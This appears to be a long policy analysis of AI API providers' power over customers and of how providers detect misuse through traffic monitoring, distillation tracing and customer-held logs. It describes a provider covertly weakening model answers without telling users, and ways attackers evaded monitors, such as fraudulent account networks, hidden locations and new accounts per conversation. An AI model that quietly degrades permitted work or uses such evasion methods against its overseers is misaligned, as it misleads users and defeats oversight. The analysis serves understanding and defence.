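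Some providers also own stakes in their customers. OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, the legal software company, and led an $8 million funding round for Cursor's maker in October 2023. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that this gives OpenAI a reason to favour Harvey over other legal start-ups. The developer of the drafting application might therefore have to worry about its supplier backing a competitor, even if the supplier never builds a legal tool.

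### Three cut-offs

Windsurf makes a coding application that competes with Cursor and Claude Code. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's direct access to Claude models within five days. Some of Windsurf's users left for a competitor.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan note that Anthropic had another incentive, because it was selling Claude Code to the same programmers.

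Later events fit Anthropic's explanation fairly well. The sale to OpenAI collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was based on Claude, although it still competed with Claude Code. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to remove a competitor, it would have had little reason to supply Windsurf under its new owner. Still, a start-up that loses its main model at five days' notice suffers much the same damage whatever the provider's motive.

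The other two cases involved rival model developers. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. According to Brookings, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with OpenAI's own models in coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Brookings says xAI had been using Cursor to help train and test its own model, but doesn't quote an explanation from Anthropic.

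The xAI case is the most relevant to what providers can see, because xAI was Cursor's customer, not Anthropic's. Blocking xAI required telling its requests apart from those of Cursor's other users. Anthropic may have recognised xAI's requests in the traffic, or Cursor may have identified them, but neither Brookings nor Ramzanali and Rajan say which. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company is "not perfectly good at preventing" other developers from using its models internally, so it evidently does not see all such use.

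All three cut-offs targeted rival model developers or a company that one of them seemed about to buy. In these cases, Anthropic did not cut off any independent application developer simply because its product competed with an Anthropic application. This is somewhat reassuring for the developer of the drafting application, unless a rival model developer such as OpenAI tries to buy the company.

A provider can also favour one customer over another without cutting anyone off. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FTC's 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading AI chips in order to serve a big model developer that was its partner. That case involved a cloud company, but a model provider could do the same with access to a fast or scarce model.

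### What the contracts forbid

As Brookings quoted them in March 2026, the three providers' terms restrict competition in different ways:

- **Anthropic** bars customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models".
- **Google** says that developers "may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services".
- **OpenAI** forbids using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

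Brookings concludes that each provider has an explicit policy that lets it disconnect competing application developers. The quoted wording supports this only for Anthropic. Google's and OpenAI's terms are about competing models, and a contract-drafting application isn't a model. (A developer that trained its own drafting model on GPT's answers might be in trouble.)

Anthropic's clause is much broader. Read literally, it could cover Cursor, or any legal application now that Anthropic sells legal tools. Anthropic doesn't enforce it that way, since it still sells to both kinds of company. But developers can't know how long this restraint will last, and every new Anthropic product brings more customers under the clause's literal terms.

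### Copying

Ramzanali and Rajan list copycat products made with customers' data among the problems that "could emerge", based on what platforms in neighbouring markets have done. They don't claim that a model provider has already done this. Four months later, Ramzanali and Wheeler proposed banning the practice, but neither their proposal nor Brookings' earlier article gives an example of a model provider doing it.

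All three papers criticize the providers, and an example of such copying would have helped their case, so the lack of one is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The evidence is weak because this kind of copying happens inside the provider, where customers can't see it, just as Fortem couldn't see Amazon's staff looking up its sales. There has also been less chance for a case to come out, because commercial AI APIs are much younger than Amazon's marketplace and fewer people have left the companies that run them.

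People often fear more than this evidence supports. After Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to a model, a columnist for The Verge warned that successful start-ups risk "being copied by your model provider", though nobody in that account said Anthropic had used Windsurf's prompts. Claude Code's launch after Cursor's success isn't evidence of copying from private data either, because Anthropic's staff could have tried Cursor, read its users' complaints online and asked programmers what they wanted.

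Better evidence would have to come from inside a provider. Access logs might show that a product manager looked up one developer's usage before a launch, or a design document might contain instructions taken from a customer's requests. A former employee could also describe such a practice, as former Amazon employees did. Without such evidence, the claim that providers use API data to copy customers' products is unproven, though the fear is reasonable because they have the means and the motive.

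### Fable 5 and the hidden limits

On 9 June 2026, in the system card (safety document) published with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it was examining the content of customers' requests, partly to stop them from developing competing models. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog post, quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced.

Fable 5 already had filters for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flagged a request, a weaker model answered it and the user saw a notice. For requests about "frontier LLM development", meaning the development of the most advanced language models, Fable itself would answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The examples were building systems that feed data into a model's initial training, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

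Anthropic listed three ways it could weaken the answers: changing the prompt before it reached the model, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. The launched system may not have used all three.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If they each sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would affect at least 30% of what they sent. The real proportion was probably lower, because companies that develop AI models tend to be heavy users.

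The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the reasons for the filter. Anthropic worried that its model would speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms, and Anthropic argued that a filter would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

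A company could sincerely hold this view and also benefit from it commercially. Another section of the same document calls the filters "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that Anthropic also saw their commercial benefit.

### The backlash

Most of the critics had two complaints. One was that Anthropic had hidden the limits. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes a small travel app with its own model for ranking search results. If Claude gave bad advice on training that model, the app's developer couldn't tell whether Claude had made an ordinary mistake or a hidden limit had taken effect. Anthropic had said the limits were narrow, but developers had no way to check. According to the system card, early prototypes of the limits had caused repeated failures in Claude's reasoning, though that is weak evidence about the version Anthropic launched.

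The other complaint was about the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard instead wanted the laboratory with the best model to agree not to use it for such research, while everyone else could. That would slow progress at the frontier, because only the leader's work can advance it.

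Howard's point is hard to answer if Anthropic's aim was to slow down AI development in general. It is weaker against the narrower aim stated in the system card, which was to avoid helping developers with poorer safeguards. But Anthropic's filter was based on the subject of a request, so a cautious developer would have received the same weakened answer as a reckless one.

Some writers defended the restriction but not the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong essay, argues that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to keep rivals from using Fable to build frontier models, even if the motive is partly competitive, but made a serious mistake by hiding the limits. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* says the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology are frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and that the limits on AI development are the damaging part.

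Anthropic backed down within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible filter takes longer to get right because users can probe it for ways around it. It said it had been able to target the hidden filter more narrowly and launch it quickly with few false alarms. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a refusal with a reason. Anthropic warned that false alarms might increase for a while.

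The Next Web pointed out that Anthropic had changed the disclosure but kept the restriction. The revised system card also omits the 0.03% estimate from its description of the filters, saying only that they should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

The restriction was still in force in the autumn. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says the restriction applies to requests that could help develop "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict, and that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger a refusal. If Anthropic refuses such a request before producing any output, it still charges for the input. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, Anthropic reported few false alarms in this category.

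According to the help page on Fable, the filters also check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A filter like this therefore has to process a developer's confidential material to detect whether the developer is competing with Anthropic. This is still very different from copying, because the filter blocks or redirects requests automatically and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that its product teams learn what the requests contained. But the episode shows that a provider can read API traffic for a partly competitive purpose, and that customers might never know unless the provider tells them.

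### What restrains providers

A developer that can switch to another provider's model has the most direct protection, especially if it has prepared, because a team that has tuned its instructions to one model for a year can't properly test a replacement in five days. But Brookings warns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might all enforce their terms against competitors, now that they want the same business customers.

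Developers can fall back on open-weight models, which no provider can withdraw once a developer is running them. Brookings quotes Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who estimated an 80% chance that a start-up seeking a16z's support uses a Chinese open model. That is an investor's impression, and Brookings adds that large companies' own developers made little use of such models. An open model that is a few months behind may be good enough for drafting contracts, but it is a poorer substitute in a coding application whose customers will leave if a rival offers something better.

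Contracts protect large customers more than small ones. A big developer could ask for written permission to compete in a particular market, or for a promise that the provider's product teams won't see its usage figures. Most start-ups have to accept the standard terms. Even a negotiated contract may not cover the next model, as Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 showed.

The law gives customers little protection for now. Under American law, even a monopolist can often refuse to deal with a competitor, and Brookings doubts that Congress will change this soon. Ramzanali and Wheeler want rules that would make providers treat similar customers alike. They report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

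Some developers also have information that providers need. Cursor tests AI models on real coding tasks from its staff and from outside traffic. Fable 5 scored 72.9% on this test, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Anthropic published the result in its system card. On a private set of legal tasks from Harvey, Fable 5 scored 13.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. A developer with a test like this can tell which provider to buy from. It also knows which answers its users accept, which a provider couldn't learn by copying the developer's instructions.

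This advantage shrinks when the provider has its own application. Anthropic can use Claude Code to see how programmers respond to suggestions, and could use a legal tool to see how users respond to suggestions about contracts. If SpaceX, which develops models, bought Cursor, it would own one of the best collections of such data outside the major laboratories.

Reputation worked faster than any of these in the Fable case. Anthropic depends on developers' trust, and the critics included safety researchers who usually support the company. But they could object only because Anthropic had described the limits in a public document. A provider that quietly used a customer's prompts to design a product would not publish such a document.

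## How well does traffic monitoring catch misuse?

Providers have used their traffic records to expose spies, extortionists and propaganda networks, but no one knows how much misuse they miss. When Javadi and colleagues proposed in 2020 that providers search their traffic for signs of misuse, hardly anyone was doing it systematically. Their examples came from face recognition, where a provider might look for customers who submit images of large crowds, search repeatedly for the same person, or check pictures for both faces and protest placards. It could also compare each customer with its own past behaviour and with other customers. Javadi and colleagues added that some attacks might be spread over many accounts, so a provider would have to look at those accounts together.

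Providers have since built most of this. The main difference is that language models can now read the traffic, so software can look for dangerous subjects as well as unusual numbers.

### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, gives the most detailed public picture of how the layers fit together:

1. Software called a classifier checks each request and can block it.
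2. Account-level checks look at details such as payment, location and irregular activity. If an account seems to be reselling Claude or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, Anthropic can ask for proof of identity.
3. Cross-session detection looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 was mainly meant to support this layer.
4. Investigators examine what the software finds, and compare it with public records and tips from outside.
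5. Anthropic bans the accounts, may alert victims, other companies or the authorities, and uses the case to improve its detection.

One case from May 2026 went through nearly all of these. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research was meant to alter how well the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

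The investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform disguised its location and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

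The classifier worked in this case, but checking one request could not have revealed the platform behind it. In other cases, no single request looks like misuse. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose users were told that everyone they met was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic acknowledges that the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

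### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which are serious misuse, and that an automated check catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The check would produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. At 15 minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

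Suppose the provider then runs a slower, more careful check on everything the first one flagged, and it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true flags and about 100 false ones. Nearly half the flags are now right, and a reviewer could get through all the remaining flags in about 45 hours. But the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 cases.

In general, if $p$ is the share of conversations that are misuse, $r$ the share of misuse that a check catches and $f$ the share of innocent conversations it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

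$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on $f$ than on $r$. If the first check caught 99% of the misuse instead of 90%, that share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent conversations instead of 0.1%, the share would rise to about 8%.

Cross-session detection can make even a weak check useful. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten accounts are responsible for all the misuse. Their users disguise it well, so a check recognises only 20% of their conversations, while still wrongly flagging 0.1% of conversations from other accounts.

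| Rule for investigating an account | Bad accounts found, out of 10 | Innocent accounts investigated |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | About 9 | About 10,000 |
| At least two flags | About 6 | About 45 |

The two-flag rule makes the workload manageable, but an attacker who used a new account for each conversation would never trigger it. This is why providers put so much effort into working out which accounts belong together.

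The example also understates the risk to innocent customers, because it treats false flags as random. A virologist or a security tester would probably set off the same check repeatedly. The two-stage example has a similar weakness, since the same cover story may get past both checks.

Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So most of the work it found was harmless, even though it had selected this traffic as suspicious.

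### Spies, extortion and fake journalists

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. A month later Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* says the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

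That report, quoted in a blog post by Christian (2025), estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at "physically impossible request rates". No human could have worked at that speed, so metadata alone might have been enough to detect automation, but not to identify an attack, because many honest customers run automated agents too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified the organisations affected and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic then built new classifiers for similar attacks.

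The September 2026 report covers cases from the previous nine months. Pogorelec cites one as an example of why single-request checks fall short. In that case, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could continue where the last one stopped. They took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

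These saved records would have helped the investigators too, because they connected sessions that might otherwise have seemed unrelated. Anthropic describes in detail how the operators worked but doesn't explain how it first noticed them.

It does explain this for some other cases, and the starting points vary. Anthropic's internal detections identified a Turkish company's platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Account metadata and flagged content pointed to military research institutions in the case of a Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. But Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from an outside research group, All Eyes on Wagner. In another case, one sign of coordination was on the public internet, where a network of fake news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes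 of each other.

OpenAI's latest report on influence operations, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russians ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, and its local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

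The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI learned about the operation from these reports, though in most cases it didn't see the Russians use ChatGPT to produce campaign material. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Anthropic's Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were.

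These are impressive finds, but they suggest that providers are best at catching people who talk freely to the model. In biology, Anthropic similarly regards openly stated bad intentions as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. A more careful group would presumably tell the model less and so appear in fewer reports.

OpenAI's cases also involved ChatGPT accounts, so it was dealing with the operators directly. It would probably have had more trouble singling them out among the users of another company's application.

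### Thousands of accounts, one customer

Account and network data are particularly important for detecting distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects answers from someone else's model on a large scale.

In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies in China can't buy access from Anthropic, so they use unofficial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and, according to Anthropic, mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

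By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It links the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. The averages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's figures for particular periods:

| Company | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
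| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

None of these averages would be unusual for a business customer. The drafting application in the earlier example sends 40,000 requests a day from one account. An account that sends six a day looks like it belongs to an occasional Claude user, and a provider that examined it alone would probably find nothing wrong.

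The accounts look suspicious when the provider examines them together. Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, and its system added the same instruction to every request. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic says it now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

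Tracing requests to a reseller is probably easier than tracing them to the reseller's customer. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but it hasn't published the evidence outsiders would need to check them.

The same is true of OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) put the number of accounts at more than 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. A provider has a good reason to keep such evidence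 secret, since publishing it would help the next group avoid detection, but it also has a commercial reason to blame a rival.

The American government has made similar accusations. On 8 September, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. The advisory supports the providers' claims much more if the agencies had their own evidence than if they relied on what the providers told them. Google also published a report on distillation attacks in 2026.

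Distillation cases raise an unusual privacy problem. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic therefore received confidential material from people who never chose to use Claude, including passwords for a Russian government database and the plans for a Chinese company's main AI programme. Its investigators learned enough about this material to describe it in a public report.

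Bans on whole networks can also affect bystanders. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported in November that OpenAI sometimes bans tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week. Some of a reseller's customers may be students or programmers who broke the provider's rules only to get cheap access, not to train a rival model. Neither company has said how many of the accounts it bans turn out to be innocent.

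### The cases that nobody reports

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. No provider has published an estimate of how much it misses, so a long list of cases could mean that detection is good, that misuse is common, or both.

The reports do contain some evidence of misses and delays:

- Anthropic found the Central African operation only after the tip from outside, even though its staff had been using Claude every day to produce political content.
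- A hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, so Anthropic's records would have attributed them to honest companies.
- A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models had confined the work to the weakest ones, where Anthropic thinks Claude mostly gave clerical help.

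A provider could estimate its miss rate by comparing two independent ways of finding misuse. In an invented example, its own systems find 40 operations in a year, and outside researchers find ten, four of which the provider already knew about. The provider has therefore caught 40% of the researchers' cases. If it caught the same share of all operations, there would be about 100 in total, and more than half would still be undetected. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the operations that are easiest to spot. Providers could also pay testers to imitate attackers and publish how many of the attempts went undetected.

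Even a perfect monitoring system would cover only one provider's traffic. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and that some groups use several AI models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human staff, and a third to edit pictures. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each provider may have seen only the harmless part. Providers can share what they find, and Anthropic contacted other AI companies in both cases, but only after it had identified the problem itself.

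Providers also can't monitor open-weight models that run on the user's own computers. The researcher who built the air-defence software used Claude and also ran another model on an internal network. Stricter monitoring may lead the most careful attackers to switch to such models, though these would often be weaker.

Providers also can't see what happens after the model answers. Anthropic says it can't see what an influence operation does once it goes live, and it relies on public sources to find out whether anyone read the articles. But a provider may catch an operation before there is anything for a social network to detect. Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they had built an audience.

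### Letting verified customers do more

Some requests are impossible to judge from their text. A company testing its own defences and a criminal may ask for the same program. Anthropic found the same problem in biology, where its classifier did little to impede two researchers redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't block the harmful work in such fields without also blocking some beneficial work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

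It already does something like this in computer security. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, customers prove who they are and explain what they do, and Anthropic relaxes some of its safeguards for them. The programme has three levels:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organisations |
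| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, up to 75 users by default |
| Specialized Access | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users by default |

An individual may have to show a passport and take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation. Anthropic works with the US government to review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

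In the base-rate example, verification should lower the share of misuse among people with wider access and give the provider a reason to dismiss many false alarms. Verification doesn't remove all false alarms, since Anthropic warns that approved customers may still find permitted work blocked. It also makes a stolen account more valuable, so Anthropic requires security measures such as frequent replacement of API keys. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys even at the lowest level.

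In exchange for wider access, customers have to let Anthropic retain their data, unless they already have its ZDR exemption for internal use.

The terms are stricter for downstream developers. A company that wants to build the programme's capabilities into a product needs separate approval for each product, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. The company also has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. It is reasonable for a safety reviewer to ask for this information, but a security start-up may be reluctant to give it to a company that also sells AI tools.

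## Can misuse be detected without the provider reading the content?

Software can search for misuse without the provider's employees reading a customer's text. But the software has to read the text, and it usually needs a stored copy to find patterns across many requests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system that gives the customer control of this copy.

### Why something has to stay

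A classifier can check a single request while the model answers it and then discard the text. Detecting misuse across sessions is harder because, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a system can't recognise behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

A provider doesn't have to store the text to detect misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic was keeping the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), to enforce its rules. A provider that kept only these results could still investigate any account flagged more than once.

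But a label records only what the classifier was set to detect at the time. Suppose someone asks on Monday which software a hospital's website runs, on Tuesday how a known flaw in that software works, and on Wednesday for a script that tests a server for the flaw. A classifier might label all three "security research, low risk", a label that would also fit a student's homework. Software that could reread the requests might detect that they all concern the same hospital. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI gave a similar example of requests that look like ordinary research separately but like an attempted cyberattack together. A provider that learns of a new kind of attack can also search stored text for earlier cases.

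Under its June 2026 rule, Anthropic kept the text itself for 30 days, which many regulated customers found hard to accept. Customer-held logs are meant to keep the text available to the software without giving it to the provider's staff.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its system on 19 August 2026 and was then testing it with early customers. For the legal-drafting application, it would work roughly like this:

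1. The application sends a request. OpenAI's servers run the model and the existing checks on that one request.
2. The prompt and answer stay on infrastructure that the developer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
3. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. They can also look for an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.
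4. If the systems find a risk, the developer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets a safety signal, which gives the category and severity but none of the text.
5. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. The developer can investigate in its own records, and can choose to share text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither seems to have happened by early December. Without the paper, it is hard to tell how OpenAI's software reaches logs on a customer's machines, how long the customer must keep them, or what happens if they go missing.

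### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, announced it on 1 September and opened a public beta in late November. The customer keeps its prompts and outputs in its own account at a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's login credentials.

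When the software finds possible misuse, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. According to Pogorelec, this record contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect it from the customer's cloud storage or feed it into the software the team already uses to track security alerts. Munish Kumar Sharma, who runs information security at the bank Wells Fargo, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

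Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. A customer that chooses only its own storage has presumably not ruled out review by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data. At about four characters per token, the drafting application's 120 million tokens a day come to about 14 gigabytes of text a month. Storing that should cost less than a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices, plus charges for reading and moving it. Checking alerts would cost more. If the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the application's 40,000 daily requests, someone would have to examine four false alarms a day, which would take an hour at 15 minutes each.

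The customer also loses some features. According to Anthropic's documentation, under EFS the API rejects new batches of requests and Anthropic's service for hosting agents doesn't run. A customer that uses its own key can't use output schemas with the most capable models. The drafting application's developer would then have to describe the output format in the instructions and check that each answer followed it.

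### What each company learns

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | Announced as a test with early customers; no sign of the planned rollout | Public beta |
| Who stores the logs | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form (in development) | The customer, if it chooses its own storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, where OpenAI stores the logs | The customer, if it chooses its own keys |
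| What software reads the logs | OpenAI's automated safety systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on some routes |
| Who receives the alert | The customer in full, OpenAI in brief | The customer |
| What the provider learns about a flag | Category and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI, with an appeal for the customer | The customer responds first; Anthropic's role is unclear |

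Anthropic's announcement says that flags go "directly to the customer" and that no review by Anthropic employees is required. It doesn't say whether Anthropic also receives a notice. Anthropic could easily collect one where it runs the software, and it plausibly does, since it has kept classifier results for ZDR customers before. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays within its systems, so Anthropic may learn nothing about individual flags there.

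A larger uncertainty in the documentation is whether Anthropic can keep flagged sessions under the new arrangement. It reserves the right to keep a flagged session for up to two years even under ZDR, and it now calls the new arrangement "EFS ZDR", so the exception, read literally, could cover EFS customers too. That would seem to conflict with Pogorelec's account that neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies retain a copy once the text has moved to the customer's storage. A bank would want this settled in its contract, since flagged conversations are the ones it would least want an outsider to hold.

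Before EFS, Gogia said the companies differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the evidence and the provider to hold only the alert. A week later, Anthropic moved close to OpenAI's position, and it may have gone further on who gets the alert.

### Is it still zero retention?

Unlike the older form of ZDR, which Anthropic now calls "Legacy ZDR", EFS requires someone to keep a copy of the text. In Anthropic's documentation, "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

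CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes a stronger claim from Anthropic, that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is too strong because, unlike zero data retention, EFS leaves a stored copy that a thief can steal and that a court may be able to order the customer to hand over.

The companies can reasonably reply that this matters little to most customers who asked for ZDR. A bank probably keeps records of its staff's work anyway, and it objected mainly to someone else holding them. But EFS would be a real problem for a company that promised to delete its clients' documents immediately.

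"Under the customer's control" also usually means stored in an account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which sell AI models. The customer relies on the cloud company not to bypass the customer's encryption keys, as it already does for its other files.

### When the customer is the problem

Alerting the customer works well when the customer is the victim. The companies whose API keys the hacktivist stole could have cancelled them the same day if they had been alerted. The customer also knows whether an employee who asked for attack software was running an authorised test. Anthropic says human reviewers of flags still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

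The same arrangement works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse. If the studio behind the fake dating profiles had used EFS, the alert would have gone to the studio, which could have ignored it or used it to learn what the software had noticed and disguise its next requests. OpenAI also sends customers the full alert, so a customer could learn from it in the same way. But OpenAI gets a signal too, and can cut off the account without waiting for the customer.

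Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what happens if a customer ignores an alert. But Anthropic decides who is eligible, and a well-known bank is less likely than an anonymous app studio to be running a fraud. Anthropic could also require customers to report how they resolved each serious case, and suspend those that don't. On Bedrock, AWS already reserves the right to suspend customers who don't answer its questions about possible violations.

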